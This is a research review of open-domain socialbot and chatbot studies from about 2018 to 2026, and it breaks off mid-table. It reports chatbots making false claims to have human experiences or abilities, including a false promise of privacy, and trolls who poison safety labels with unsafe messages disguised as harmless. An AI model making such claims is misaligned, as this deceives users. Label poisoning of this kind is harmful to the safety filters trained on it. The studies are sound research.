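The predictor relied more on the user's earlier turns than on the quality of the reply. On the control sample, its estimates correlated at 0.26 with whether the user had already complained, 0.21 with whether the user's turn was unclear, and only 0.02 with whether the bot had made an error.

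See and Manning explain that a user's complaint is easier to recognise than a bot's error. Words such as "stop" clearly signal a complaint, but a network needs some knowledge of family life to detect the error when a bot says it is sorry about a visit to a grandmother.

The training target probably contributed as well. The predictor learned to forecast complaints, and most errors did not lead to one. Even a perfect list of the bot's errors would have been of little help with that task, while an earlier complaint multiplied the odds of several kinds of later complaint. A better network trained on the same target might therefore still give little weight to errors. (The team behind Viola took a different course in 2021 and retrained its response ranker.)

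The predictor did learn something from the replies. When the researchers trained it on the reply alone, the correlation was still 0.23, compared with 0.25 for the earlier discussion alone. It learned, for example, that "What happened?" and "What are you doing?" were often followed by complaints, while "Did you have fun?" seldom was. But the bot tended to ask the first two after a negative or unclear answer, so the questions themselves may not have caused the complaints.

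### Choosing the reply least likely to annoy

See and Manning then used the predictor to rank responses. They sampled 400 exchanges and kept the 270 in which the user was clear and not already dissatisfied, since the generator could rarely do well in the others. For each exchange, the generator produced 20 replies. A team member compared two of them without knowing which was which. One had the lowest predicted risk of a complaint, and the other was chosen at random from the remaining 19.

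The team member preferred the predictor's choice in 46.3% of cases and the random reply in 35.6%, and had no preference in the rest. The researchers report p = 0.03, meaning a gap this large would arise about 3% of the time if the two were equally good. That figure fits a one-sided test, which counts only gaps in the predictor's favour. A two-sided test on the same numbers gives about 0.06, so the evidence is suggestive but not strong.

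The predictor could pick better replies even though its estimates had no relation to the bot's errors, probably because all 20 candidates answer the same user. Suppose, hypothetically, that an irritated user raises the predicted risk by 30 percentage points and a poor reply raises it by three. Across different conversations, differences in the users' moods make it hard to see the effect of reply quality. Within one conversation, the 30 points apply to every candidate, so only differences between the replies affect their ranking.

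The team compared the predictor with a randomly chosen reply, not with the live bot's rule of choosing the longest reply that contained a question, so it may not have improved on what the bot already did. Stanford AI Lab wrote afterwards that the team had not yet built the predictor into Chirpy Cardinal, and its effect on real users is unknown.

### Satisfaction in the 2018 competition

Choi, Ahmadvand and Agichtein had earlier tried to judge users' satisfaction from conversations with Emory University's socialbot (*Offline and Online Satisfaction Prediction in Open-Domain Conversational Systems*, 2019). Their model, ConvSAT, estimated whether the user was satisfied with the conversation so far after each turn. It used the words and 51 measurements of behaviour, including how long the user hesitated, how many topics they had rejected and the speech recogniser's confidence score.

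Alexa users rated only whole conversations, so two of the team's annotators read 93 of them and judged the user's satisfaction at every turn. ConvSAT's predictions matched these judgements 79.3% of the time. Always giving the more common answer would have scored 56.8%, and a few simple rules, such as treating four or more turns on one topic as a sign of satisfaction, scored 73.5%. For whole conversations, ConvSAT predicted whether the user's own rating was above 3.5 with 73.1% accuracy, compared with 59.1% for always giving the more common answer. With 93 conversations, the margin of error is about nine points.

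The team also gave ConvSAT the spelling of each word, hoping it would cope better with misrecognised names. In their examples, "Mercedes" became "Sadis" and "Aston Martin" became "Ask Tony Martin". Removing the spelling lowered accuracy only from 79.3% to 79.2%. Removing the behavioural measurements as well lowered it to 77.3%. A long hesitation was one of the strongest signals, perhaps because users didn't know what to say after a nonsensical reply. Hesitation can also cut the next transcript short.

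ConvSAT's accuracy looks much better than the Stanford predictor's correlation of 0.30 partly because its task was easier. ConvSAT could use everything up to the end of a turn to judge a state that often lasts for several turns, while the Stanford model had to forecast one user's next remark. The Emory annotators also considered the quality of the replies and any recognition errors, so their labels partly reflect how good the conversation looked to an outsider.

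### What users don't put into words

Both teams relied on outsiders to judge when a user was dissatisfied. *Beyond Fluent Responses* (Saito, Numaya and colleagues, 2026) instead used a collection of typed ChatGPT conversations in which the users themselves had marked the replies that dissatisfied them. The English part contains 107 conversations and 824 user messages, 17.8% of which followed a marked reply. The researchers tested whether a program could pick out those messages.

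They used the same measure as See and Manning, on which random guessing would score about 0.18 here. A small version of BERT trained on these conversations scored 0.33 when given only the user's message. OpenAI's GPT-5.1, which had no such training, scored 0.26 on the same input. Its score fell to 0.20 when the researchers also included the reply the user was responding to. It seems to have misclassified ordinary changes of subject as annoyance.

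Much of the dissatisfaction was barely visible in the text. One user asked for "10 more" unusual uses for a brick, marked the reply as dissatisfying, and followed up with "5 more". Another wrote only "SHORTER". Comparing a message with the user's previous one helped some methods detect dissatisfaction, because a sudden change of style can signal irritation. One method, which flagged unusual messages, improved from 0.20 to 0.33.

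The Stanford detector's 0.79 is not comparable with these scores because it measures how well a program finds turns that a reader would call a complaint, which excludes users who are annoyed but say nothing. Saito and colleagues show how much such a definition may leave out, though their dataset is small and messages from the same conversation could appear in both the training and the test data. Their users were also typing, so the programs could not use pauses, and hesitation was among the strongest signals in the Emory study.

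## 2021: the failures explained by training data, and bots that talk as if they were human

See and Manning classified the mistakes of one neural generator. The team behind Viola, a bot in the next Alexa Prize, tried to explain why neural generators make such mistakes. Viola relied on these generators more than most of its rivals did, and most of its replies came from three: BlenderBot, a version of DialoGPT trained on improvised theatre, and one supplied by Amazon. Users rated Viola 3.32 on average during the semifinals.

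Cho and colleagues mainly blamed the failures on distribution shift. Unlike the people in the training conversations, Viola's users spoke instead of typing, some were capricious or malicious, and they did not treat the bot as an equal.

The team based this diagnosis on reading its conversations and did not count how many failures each difference caused. It is therefore a set of proposed mechanisms, and some may matter much more than others. (In the Stanford sample, unclear user turns explained only a small part of the errors.)

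### Answering nonsense as if it made sense

People who type can take their time and correct their mistakes, so typed conversations contain very few meaningless turns. A person who hears nonsense will usually ask what the speaker meant, but a generator trained on typed text has almost no examples of this to learn from. In its training data, the next speaker nearly always gave a proper answer, so the generator also answers a garbled transcript, using whatever words it can, as the model did when it treated the word "hungry" in a bad transcript as talk of food.

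Viola's generators also handled user confusion poorly. After a bad reply, users said "what" several times or told Alexa it was crazy. The generators often went off on a tangent, continuing from Viola's earlier lines instead of responding to the user. The team wrote rules to catch these complaints and answered them with templates. This works for complaints because users word them in similar ways, whereas the errors in garbled transcripts vary from one transcript to the next.

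The generator Amazon supplied offers some support for the diagnosis. Amazon had trained it on earlier Alexa Prize conversations as well as Topical-Chat, and it seemed to cope quite well with noisy transcripts. This was only the team's impression, and they did not know exactly which conversations Amazon had used.

### Why users say so little

Alexa cuts off people who pause to think, so members of the Viola team felt rushed when they tested the bot aloud, and tried to plan a whole answer and then say it without pausing. Cho and colleagues argue that users soon notice the cutoffs and keep their answers short to improve their chances of being understood. A short answer is then partly a product of the device and does not necessarily mean the user is bored.

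In experiments published in 2021, users of Stanford's Chirpy Cardinal spoke about four words at a time, while the crowdworkers who typed Topical-Chat wrote nearly 20. Even a person would struggle to keep a conversation going with someone who says so little, and the generators had few training examples of how to do it.

Bots often respond to short answers by asking more questions, which tend to draw more short answers. Paranjape and colleagues noticed in 2020 that repeatedly asking users to name something, such as a place they would love to visit, led to "decision fatigue", and many users could not think of anything. Others told the bot it asked too many questions.

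### Getting users to take the lead

In *Effective Social Chatbot Strategies for Increasing User Initiative*, Hardy, Paranjape and Manning (2021) tested ways to break this pattern. They defined initiative as how much a user's turn changes the course of the conversation. Answering "yes" to "Do you like dogs?" shows none, and naming dogs as a favourite animal shows a little. Adding "I want to get a golden retriever" counts as medium initiative, and asking the bot a question or giving it a command counts as high. A separate level, "abrupt", covers turns such as "This is boring."

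The researchers changed Chirpy Cardinal's lines at random during live conversations and measured the length of the users' answers.

| Change to the bot's lines | User turns collected | Average answer without the change | Average answer with the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| A statement instead of a question | 8,889 (both statement tests) | 3.55 words | 4.36 words |
| A personal opinion instead of a general statement | (same turns) | 4.15 words | 4.61 words |
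| No questions, where the bot could omit them | 157,363 (all question frequencies) | 3.77 words | 4.01 words |
| "I see" or similar in place of a third of neural replies | 23,783 (all frequencies) | 4.11 words | 4.39 words |

All four differences are statistically significant, but each is less than one word. Answers to bare statements were 23% longer than answers to questions but contained no more noun phrases, whose number roughly indicates how many things a user mentions. Brief acknowledgements such as "I see" worked best in moderation. When the bot said nothing else, some users replied with "yep" or repeated what they had just said.

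Three graduate students, who didn't know what the changes were, also judged samples of 50 turns with and without each change. Users took medium or high initiative in 21 turns after a bare statement, compared with seven without one. But turns with no initiative also rose, from eight to 22, because a statement lets users say little in reply. Personal opinions did better, raising turns with medium or high initiative from nine to 27 and those with none only from ten to 15.

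Ratings fell slightly when the bot asked fewer questions. Hardy and colleagues suspect that users introduced subjects and asked questions that the bot could not handle, because its designers had expected it to lead. Chi, Chiam and colleagues, of the next Chirpy Cardinal team, also report in *Neural, Neural Everywhere* that the earlier bot struggled when a user challenged it, ranted or asked for clarification, and that the conversation often derailed completely. Drawing users out therefore brings the length of their turns a little closer to that of typed text, but takes the conversation further from what the developers prepared. A mixture may be safer, since *An Approach to Inference-Driven Dialogue Management within a Social Chatbot* (2021) reports that users of another socialbot were more engaged when it alternated between direct questions and remarks that left them free to respond as they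 liked.

Some of Stanford's prompts were also untrue, such as one in which the bot said it had eaten a lot of ice cream the day before. Users did not give longer answers to these invented experiences than to opinions, and they mentioned fewer things, so a developer would lose little by leaving the invented experiences out.

### What changes when one speaker is a machine

Crowdworkers and Reddit users talk to each other as equals. A socialbot has a different role, and this changes both what users say to it and what it should say back.

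According to Hardy and colleagues, people usually phrase requests to each other as questions, but they often steer a socialbot with commands. Viola's users might also ask it to play a song or open another Alexa program, neither of which it could do. No one asks this of a stranger in a getting-to-know-you conversation, so a generator trained on such conversations is likely to respond to a song request by chatting about music.

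A bot also has duties that a friend does not. The competition's rules required socialbots to decline to give medical, financial or legal advice and direct users elsewhere, for instance to a human expert. Two crowdworkers may discuss a sore knee or a parking fine, and a model that imitates them will do the same.

Many users were curious about Viola itself. Human dialogue contains answers to questions such as "What's your favourite food?", but they come from different people, so a bot that draws on them may contradict itself. The team therefore wrote fixed answers about Viola's preferences, with a reason for each. It also prepared template replies for users who pointed out contradictions, for example by reminding the bot that it had just claimed to like hiking.

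Unlike the people in its training conversations, a bot does not eat or go shopping, so their true answers become false when it repeats them. Training it on more human conversations would only strengthen its habit of making such claims. Cho and colleagues found that users, who generally knew that a bot could not do these things, reacted badly to the claims.

Viola had a filter for replies that falsely claimed human experiences. The team gave a small text classifier examples such as "I just got back from getting groceries for dinner" and discarded any candidate reply it classified the same way. The classifier was brittle, and an irrelevant punctuation mark could change its answer. The team does not report how many false claims the filter caught. Viola still made such claims in a sample conversation with the team. Its BlenderBot component said that it had always wanted to go to Las Vegas, and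 a hand-written template said that the bot had been watching a lot of films.

Some lines gave the bot a fictional life as a machine instead. Viola passed on news from a "robot cousin". In a sample dialogue, Chirpy Cardinal told a user that it liked to eat fish and chips "up here in the cloud", and later that it was hungry. These claims are still false, though people are unlikely to mistake them for a human's account of their day.

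Chirpy Cardinal's users gave higher ratings when the bot opened with a question about food, and Chi and colleagues eventually made this the standard opening for new users. The question is about the user's own meal, and almost anyone can say what they had for lunch, so the higher ratings do not mean that people enjoy hearing a bot pretend to eat.

### Which claims people find impossible

Gros, Li and Yu (2022), in *Robots-Dont-Cry*, measured how often the usual training data contains lines a machine could not truthfully say. They took 100 two-turn excerpts from each of nine sources and asked crowdworkers to imagine that a machine had spoken the second turn. Some workers pictured a friendly humanoid robot and others a chatbot from 2027. The workers rated from 1 to 5 how possible it was for the machine to say the line truthfully. A line counted as possible if its mean and median ratings were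 both at least 3.

| Source of the lines | Judged impossible for a machine |
|---|---|
| MultiWOZ (restaurant bookings and similar tasks) | Almost none |
| EmpatheticDialogues, listener's lines | About 10% |
| Wizard of Wikipedia (chat based on articles) | About 14% |
| Reddit | About 20% |
| Multi-Session Chat (crowdworkers playing characters) | About 30% |
| BlenderBot's replies to people | About a third |
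| Character descriptions from Persona-Chat | About half |

With about 100 lines from each source, these percentages could be off by up to ten points, but the pattern still fits the Viola team's account. Lines were most often impossible for a machine where researchers had asked people to talk about themselves, and BlenderBot, trained on a similar mixture, made impossible claims about as often as the crowdworkers playing characters. Gros and colleagues say a full character description is three to five sentences long. If each sentence had an independent 50% chance of being possible for a machine, about 13% of three-sentence descriptions (0.5^3) and 3% of five-sentence ones (0.5^5) would be possible throughout.

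Raters disagreed about what machines can do. Those over 50 and those who rarely used voice assistants thought machines could do less. Of 215 written explanations for low ratings, 80 were unclear and 25 said that a machine can't have feelings or preferences. On that view, the personal opinions that worked well at Stanford are also false claims. When raters imagined a humanoid robot instead of a chatbot, the average rating rose only from 3.48 to 3.62, so giving the bot a body would not remove the problem.

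The researchers also trained classifiers that a bot could use as a filter. One of the best found 84% of the impossible lines in the test data, but only 41% of the lines it flagged were impossible. If 19 of 100 replies were impossible, it would remove 16 of them along with 23 harmless replies. A bot with many candidate replies can lose some good ones and still have others to use, but Gros and colleagues considered all their classifiers too weak for a public system. Disagreement among raters was part of the difficulty, because it limited even a perfect classifier to 87% accuracy.

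A developer can also tell a language model that it is a machine. The researchers gave several versions of GPT-3 an opening text describing the speaker as an AI assistant, followed by 40 human turns that had led to low-rated replies. About 17% of the largest model's answers still described things impossible for a machine, with a margin of error from 8% to 25%. Models with about 1 billion parameters did no worse than those with about 175 billion.

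About 70% of ordinary chit-chat is already possible for a machine, so a bot can be good company without the other 30%. Gros and colleagues give this reply to developers who would object that a chatbot is meant to sound human, and that Alan Turing made successful imitation a goal of the field in 1950. They recommend that researchers collect data differently. People who write a bot's lines should know that they are playing a machine, and raters should judge whether a reply is good for a chatbot to give. Unlike a filter, this would supply the missing examples of what a bot should say instead.

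### Human-like claims in large language models

Later language models make fewer claims of this kind but still talk in other human-like ways. *Multi-turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models* (Ibrahim, Akbulut and colleagues, 2025) tested four models from 2024: Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Mistral Large. Another language model played the user in 960 typed conversations with each, opening with lines designed to elicit human-like behaviour, such as a question about the model's childhood. Three more models checked every reply for 13 kinds of human-like behaviour, and a count covered a fourteenth, the use of words such as "I".

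All four models often said "I" and often validated the user's feelings. They claimed to have a body much less often. The researchers suspect that developers train models not to mention a family or childhood but encourage them to be friendly. If so, this training has corrected some of what the models learned from human text, but they still act as if they had a relationship with the user.

For nine of the 14 behaviours, at least half of the first appearances came after the opening exchange, so a single-question test would have missed them. A model that had made one human-like claim was also more likely to make another in its next reply. The earlier claim may have made the later one more likely, since the model was continuing a conversation that contained it. But some opening questions prompt such claims more than others, which would produce the same pattern.

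These habits affect how people see a chatbot. Ibrahim and colleagues had 1,101 people talk to a version of Gemini instructed to act either very human-like or less so. On average, people rated the very human-like version 4.0 out of 5 for human-likeness and the other 3.25.

Viola's developers mainly worried that false claims would bother users who recognized them as false, but more recent work is about users who believe such claims. Diefenbach and Ullrich (2026), in *Why We Need to Destroy the Illusion of Speaking to A Human*, point out that people usually give at least indirect hints of how sure they are, while a language model's wording is no guide to its certainty. They argue that interfaces should remind people that they are not talking to a person. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) includes a label for messages in which a chatbot claims abilities it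 lacks, such as performing physical tasks or keeping a user's information private. Believing a false promise of privacy may harm a user more than hearing a bot say it has been shopping.

### Retraining the ranker on its own bad options

The Viola team also tested part of its diagnosis directly, by retraining the response ranker. The ranker turns a candidate reply into one list of numbers, y, and the conversation so far into several lists, x₁ to x_m. The candidate's score is

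y · (w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_m x_m)

The dot means multiplying two lists number by number and adding the results. The weights w depend on the candidate and are larger for the parts of the conversation that match it best.

The team took 965 conversations between Viola and its users and kept every candidate reply that had passed the filters, whether or not Viola had said it. Annotators marked about 59,000 of these candidates as good or bad, with just over half marked good. They assumed that every factual statement was correct, because the ranker could not check them.

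The team then retrained the ranker in two ways, using both the new data and ConvAI2, the crowdworkers' getting-to-know-you conversations. Either way, the ranker learned to score a good reply above a set of wrong ones, but the wrong ones came from different places:

- With **batch negatives**, the wrong replies were good replies to other conversations in the same training batch.
- With **inline negatives**, they were the bad candidates that Viola's generators had produced for the same conversation. If there were fewer than nine, the team added random lines from ConvAI2.

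| Ranker | Correct on ConvAI2 | Correct on Viola's conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 5.0% | 54.9% |
| Amazon's conversation evaluator | 8.2% | 57.3% |
| Stock ranker | 66.5% | 58.2% |
| Retrained with batch negatives | 70.3% | 59.1% |
| Retrained with inline negatives | 68.2% | 69.5% |

Batch negatives are easy to reject because most are about a different subject from the conversation. A ranker can do well by choosing the reply that is on the right subject, but this hardly helps when all the candidates are. One user in the annotated data said that they go to Charlottesville. In a candidate reply, the bot said it loved Charlottesville, admitted it had never been there, and asked what the user had eaten for dinner. Matching by subject would favour this reply because it mentions the town. A ranker has to learn that a reply can be on the subject and still be bad, and inline negatives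 provide thousands of examples.

The comparison also suggests that the ranker had mostly lacked training on the generators' own mistakes. Both retrained rankers learned from real users' transcripts and from good replies to them. If unfamiliar user language had been the ranker's main difficulty, batch negatives should have helped a lot, but they added less than one point, while inline negatives added 11. This inference is not certain, because only three of the 20 examples in each mixed batch came from Viola.

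With 488 turns in the test set, each score has a margin of error of about four points, so the 11-point gain is probably real and the one-point gain may not be. The retrained ranker still chose a bad reply about three times in ten, though some of those turns may have had no good candidate. The scores also measure agreement with the team's own annotators, not with users. *A Systematic Evaluation of Response Selection for Open Domain Dialogue* (2022) also had people judge several real candidates for each turn, because randomly sampled wrong replies are not reliably hard to tell from good ones.

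The stock ranker's 66.5% was itself a drop from the more than 89% it had scored on ConvAI2 when it was also given descriptions of the speakers' characters. Viola had no such descriptions of its users, so the team removed them from the test.

### Why the rise in ratings proves little

In the week after the team gave the ranker with inline negatives to most of Viola's users, the seven-day average rating rose from 3.361 to 3.395. The ranker with batch negatives went to a smaller experimental group, whose ratings fell. The ranker with inline negatives had also done better in the test, but the ratings are weak evidence that users noticed the difference.

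The team compared ratings before and after each change, so anything else that changed that week could have affected the ratings. Some of Viola's generators sometimes broke down, and the team blamed slow replies for many low ratings that March. The experimental group's ratings had begun to fall days before it got its new ranker.

The rise of 0.034 points is also very small, and the team does not report how many people left ratings. If individual ratings had a standard deviation of 1.3 (an assumed figure), the rise would exceed the usual margin of error only with about 11,000 or more ratings in each week. The team could have tested the new ranker better by randomly assigning users to the old or the new one during the same week.

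### Learning from bad conversations

Because a better ranker can't help if every candidate is bad, the Viola team also used conversations that users had rated 1 to improve a generator. The team had GPT-3 write an alternative to each of the bot's turns, based on up to 100 words of the preceding dialogue, and then trained a version of DialoGPT on up to 20,000 lines of the result.

Some of the rewrites were clear improvements. When a user said their day had been "not so great", Viola replied, "How dare you say that on our banner!" GPT-3 wrote that it was sorry to hear that and asked whether the user wanted to talk about it. Other rewrites were no better than the original. When a user asked for "anything other than chicken", GPT-3 asked whether they liked to talk about chicken. The team picked these examples by hand and does not report how often the rewrites were better. GPT-3 had also learned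 from human text, so it could reintroduce claims that only a human could make. The live bot chose the resulting generator's replies only a few times. Those conversations had fairly high ratings, but there were too few to tell whether the rewrites helped.

Cho and colleagues proposed to make this a regular process:

1. Rules or classifiers find conversations in which the user's turns are repetitive and very short, make no sense even in context, or express confusion or annoyance.
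2. A person or a language model writes a suitable reply for each of these points.
3. The developers add the new examples to the training data, retrain the bot and repeat the process with its next conversations.

This process could supply examples that an existing corpus lacks, which reweighting the corpus can't do. It also avoids Tay's mistake, because users provide only the situations, not the replies. By repeating the process, developers would collect conversations shaped by the current bot's mistakes instead of its predecessor's.

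The team proposed this as future work and did not test the whole loop. The first step is probably the weakest, because only 15% of the errors in the Stanford sample drew an immediate complaint, so a search for annoyed users would miss most of them. The second step requires deciding what a bot should say to an abusive user, and the researchers accept that there is no single right answer.

The Viola team had hoped users' voices would help it find bad turns. Towards the end of the semifinals, Amazon began giving the university teams three scores for each spoken turn, calculated from the audio. They estimated how pleased the user was with Alexa, how intense the user's emotion was, and how positive it was. None of the scores correlated with users' ratings of the conversation. The team tried the average, highest and lowest scores, and tried using only the last turn or the last three, with nearly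 the same result.

The team had only 12 days of data, from a period when the bot was mostly stable, so there may have been too little variation to detect. The scores may also have reflected annoyance unrelated to Viola's replies. For part of that time, an update made the speech recogniser transcribe "stop" as "stapp", which frustrated people who were trying to leave.

Amazon's own researchers did find a link between emotion scores and users' ratings, but it was weak. In *Speech Sentiment and Customer Satisfaction Estimation in Socialbot Conversations*, the highest correlation was 0.28, which accounts for about 8% of the variation in ratings, and it came from satisfaction scores that human annotators had assigned. Annotators' estimates of how satisfied a user had been with the conversation correlated with the user's own rating at only 0.22. Much of what determines a rating may therefore be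 inaudible even to a person, which would limit any detector trained to predict it.

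## 2022 to 2026: training and testing with users who do not cooperate

Viola's developers proposed repeatedly retraining a bot on its own conversations but did not test the whole cycle. Meta completed one round of such a cycle after putting a chatbot on a public website in 2022. A bot that learns from the public also learns from people who want it to fail, as Tay did, so Meta's researchers had to work out whose contributions to trust. Other researchers have instead written programs that simulate difficult users.

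### A game in which players and bots are equals

The simplest way to learn from users is to treat what they say as examples of what the bot should say. This works only if both sides have the same role. Shuster, Urbanek and colleagues (2020), in *Deploying Lifelong Open-Domain Dialogue Learning*, met this condition with LIGHT, a free text game set in a medieval fantasy world. The player and the bot were each given a character and talked in character for six turns each, so a line that a player wrote as a thief could also serve as an example for the bot when it played a thief. Players had a reason to write well because a program awarded them stars for good acting and ranked them on a leaderboard.

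The researchers first trained the bot on 8,538 conversations between crowdworkers playing the same kind of characters, then added players' lines from the game in two batches. They measured how often a model picked a player's true next line from 20 candidates:

- 81.6% after training on the crowdworkers' conversations alone
- 84.6% after adding about 51,000 examples from players
- 87.6% after adding another 180,000

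Part of this improvement came from having more data. But when the researchers trained models on equal amounts of each kind of data, the players' lines still gave better results, 83.6% compared with 80.6% on a similar test. The players' lines also cost about a fifth as much each, since the only expense was advertising the game.

The players' lines averaged 12 words, compared with 18 for the crowdworkers. Players used "ur" 93 times as often, "smiles" 13 times as often and "stab" more than eight times as often, while the crowdworkers talked more about farms and harvests. Training a bot only on the crowdworkers' dialogue would have given it few examples of how people talk when they want an adventure.

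Training on careless players' conversations did little harm. When the researchers removed the conversations with the lowest acting scores, accuracy fell slightly, from 87.1% to 86.7%, and a stricter cut lowered it to 85.4%. However, the test conversations all came from players who had earned at least nine stars, so these figures don't measure how well the bot handled careless players.

Players themselves benefited only slightly. After talking to a model trained on both kinds of data, they were 1.3 percentage points more likely to go on to another conversation, with a margin of error of 0.7. They were less likely to continue after talking to a larger model, which made fewer mistakes but was more often boring.

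The game also avoided two problems that socialbots have. A thief in the game can threaten to steal another character's money as part of the role, but the same line from a company's bot to a customer would be a real threat. The LIGHT bot chose its replies from existing lines that the researchers had checked for offensive language, so it could not invent a new insult.

### BlenderBot 3 and its users

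In August 2022, Meta opened a website where adults in the United States could type to BlenderBot 3, a neural generator with 175 billion parameters that could also search the web. *BlenderBot 3* (Shuster, Xu and colleagues, 2022) reports that users could give any reply a thumbs up or down. After a thumbs down, they could choose a reason, such as "Nonsensical / Incorrect", and the bot apologised. The researchers planned to retrain the bot later, in large batches, so that users could not change the live bot's behaviour as Tay's users had.

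A classifier and a keyword list checked both the user's message and the bot's reply. If either seemed unsafe, the bot changed the subject, as Stanford's bot had done with offensive users. Shuster and colleagues acknowledge that people could still get past these safeguards.

The LIGHT method would not have worked here. In an early sample, crowdworkers judged 31% of users' messages to be bad, and 42% of those (13% of all messages) to be rude or inappropriate. Shuster and colleagues add that the method does not suit conversations in which people treat a bot as an assistant, because the bot should not treat those people as assistants in return.

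A larger analysis appeared the next year. Xu, Ju and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions*, studied 227,637 conversations from the first 15 weeks. They called a conversation adversarial if the safety classifier had flagged more than 5% of its messages, which was the case for 26% of the conversations. This is a broad definition. The average conversation had about 23 messages, so two flagged messages were enough. Crowdworkers then judged samples of messages from each group:

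| Messages | Standard conversations | Adversarial conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Users' messages judged good | 75.4% | 45.5% |
| Users' messages judged inappropriate | 4.8% | 23.0% |
| Bot's messages judged good | 85.5% | 77.2% |
| Bot's messages judged inappropriate | 0.6% | 2.4% |

The bot was about four times as likely to say something inappropriate in an adversarial conversation, and it made more mistakes of every other kind too. The users' hostility may have caused some of these mistakes, but it may also have been a reaction to them, as the Stanford complaints suggested. Nearly half of the users' messages in adversarial conversations were good, so discarding those conversations would waste a lot of usable data.

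### Separating helpful users from trolls

Ju, Xu and colleagues at Meta studied this problem in a separate experiment, reported in *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case* (2022). In their setup, users label messages as safe or unsafe, and a classifier learns from the labels. Some of these users are trolls, who give wrong labels on purpose.

All the filters begin with the same check. A program splits the labelled messages into several parts, trains a model on all but one, and uses it to predict the labels in the remaining part. It repeats this until every message has a prediction. A label is suspect if the model gives it a low probability.

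A per-message filter removes only the suspect labels. A per-user filter removes everything from a person if too large a share of their labels is suspect.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a helper and a troll label four messages each. The model gives the helper's labels probabilities of 0.9, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4 of being right, and the troll's labels 0.2, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. A per-message filter with a threshold of 0.5 removes the helper's fourth label and keeps the troll's fourth. If the helper's fourth label was correct, as it may well have been, the filter has removed an example the model could have learned from. A per-user filter that allows up to half of a person's labels to fall below the threshold keeps all four of the helper's labels and none of the troll's.

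The researchers also tried a blended score for each label:

score = α × (probability that this label is right) + (1 − α) × (average probability for the same user's other labels)

With α set to 0.5, a user's record can outweigh the plausibility of a label. The helper's doubtful label scores 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.87, or 0.63, and is kept. The troll's most plausible label scores 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.2, or 0.4, and is removed.

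Removing all of a troll's data discards some useful data, because many trolls sometimes tell the truth. A combined filter therefore removes all data from only the worst users, then removes suspect labels from everyone else.

Ju and colleagues tested the filters with simulated users, on messages whose true labels they knew. Half of the users were trolls who gave the wrong label 80% of the time, so about 40% of all labels were wrong. The table shows how often the finished classifier made mistakes.

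| Filter | Classifier's error rate |
|---|---|
| None | 31% |
| Per user | 23% |
| Per message | 19% |
| Blended score | 15% |
| Combined per user and per message | 12% |
| Perfect removal of trolls | 8% |

Removing whole users therefore helped less than removing individual messages, and filters based on both worked best. When there were no trolls, filtering did slight harm because it removed some honest labels; the combined filter raised the error rate from 4% to 5%. Each test used only about 200 training labels, so each lost label mattered more than it would on a busy public site.

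All the filters failed against one kind of troll, who submits only unsafe messages, words them so that they look harmless, and labels them all as safe. The classifier's error rate was 21% without filtering, 28% with the combined filter, and 38% with the per-user filter. Nobody in the training data had labelled such messages correctly, so the model had no examples to show that these labels were wrong. Ju and colleagues think trolls like this are realistic.

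They also applied the blended score to 527 real messages from BlenderBot 3's users. These messages had no user labels, so the researchers scored their safety with an existing classifier and compared the results with crowdworkers' judgements. Considering a user's other messages made it easier to find unsafe ones, because people who sent one unsafe message were more likely to send others. The test measured how well the filter found unsafe messages, not whether filtering improved the chatbot.

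### What the public's feedback was worth

Xu and colleagues found that a per-user filter on BlenderBot 3's feedback made little difference. They trained a reward model, a classifier that predicts whether people will judge a reply good or bad, on 94,428 thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Its accuracy was 80.7% without the filter and 82.0% with it. A reward model trained on 22,928 crowdworker judgements was 88.8% accurate, and adding the filtered ratings raised this only to 89.2%.

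The comparison probably favours the crowdworkers, since the test also used annotators' judgements. But it suggests that trolls were not the main problem with the feedback. Crowdworkers often disagreed with users who had apparently answered in good faith. They rated as good 53% of the replies that users had marked as nonsensical (48% in adversarial conversations and 54% in standard ones). Filtering out trolls would not resolve these disagreements, and the crowdworkers were not necessarily right, since only the users knew what they themselves had meant.

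The researchers then trained a smaller, 3-billion-parameter version of the bot on different parts of the conversations. They used the reward model to estimate the share of good replies.

| Conversation data used in training | Replies the reward model judged good |
|---|---|
| None | 83.3% |
| All users' turns | 79.0% |
| All the bot's turns | 84.2% |
| Bot's turns, with users' thumbs up and down | 85.1% |
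| Bot's turns, labelled by the reward model | 90.4% |
| The same, plus a second round of newly generated replies | 94.5% |

Imitating users made the bot worse, the opposite of the result in LIGHT. This is probably because a third of the users' turns were bad and the test covered only the bot's side of the conversation.

The more successful versions were trained on the bot's own replies, both good and bad. For good replies, training raised the probability of each word as usual. For bad ones, it lowered the probability of each word relative to another word to which the model gave a high probability at that point. Users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings alone helped little because they covered only about 4% of the bot's messages, whereas the reward model could label all of them.

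The 94.5% figure is inflated because the same reward model labelled the training data and scored the test. Word overlap with replies written by members of the lab, a separate measure, rose only from 16.5 to 17.8. The evidence for the full-size bot is stronger. Human evaluators judged 85.3% of BlenderBot 3's replies to be good, compared with 94.4% for its successor, BlenderBot 3x.

After training on the reward model's labels, the small bot gave better replies on average, but the share of its replies that were safe in the most adversarial conversations fell from 64.2% to 59.8%. The researchers therefore added examples in which the bot responded to unsafe conversations by saying that the subject seemed sensitive and asking to talk about something else.

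At first they used one fixed sentence, and the bot learned to say it in safe conversations too. Almost all its replies were safe, but the share judged good dropped from 90.4% to 39.7%. They fixed this by varying the sentence, naming the topic in it, and training the bot not to use it in safe conversations. The share of good replies returned to 90.4%, and 99.6% of replies in the most adversarial conversations were safe.

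### Simulated users who get in the way

Training a bot through conversations with the public exposes people to it before it is finished, and developers can't test a new version against the same user's behaviour. A user simulator, a program that plays the user, avoids both problems. Most recent simulators are large language models prompted to act as a customer with a goal, such as changing a flight. They tend to be more cooperative than real customers.

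Shim, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Non-Collaborative User Simulators for Tool Agents*, built user simulators that behave badly in four ways and tested them on tool agents, which are language models that carry out tasks by calling other software. The tests used 89 booking tasks, for restaurants, hotels, taxis and trains, and 157 customer-service tasks, for an airline and a shop. The second column below gives the average relative loss in success rate across five models and both sets of tasks, so a fall from 50% to 40% counts as a 20% loss. The last column shows the strongest of the five models, OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini, on the booking tasks.

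| Simulated behaviour | Average loss of success | GPT-4.1-mini's success (92.7% with a cooperative user) |
|---|---|---|
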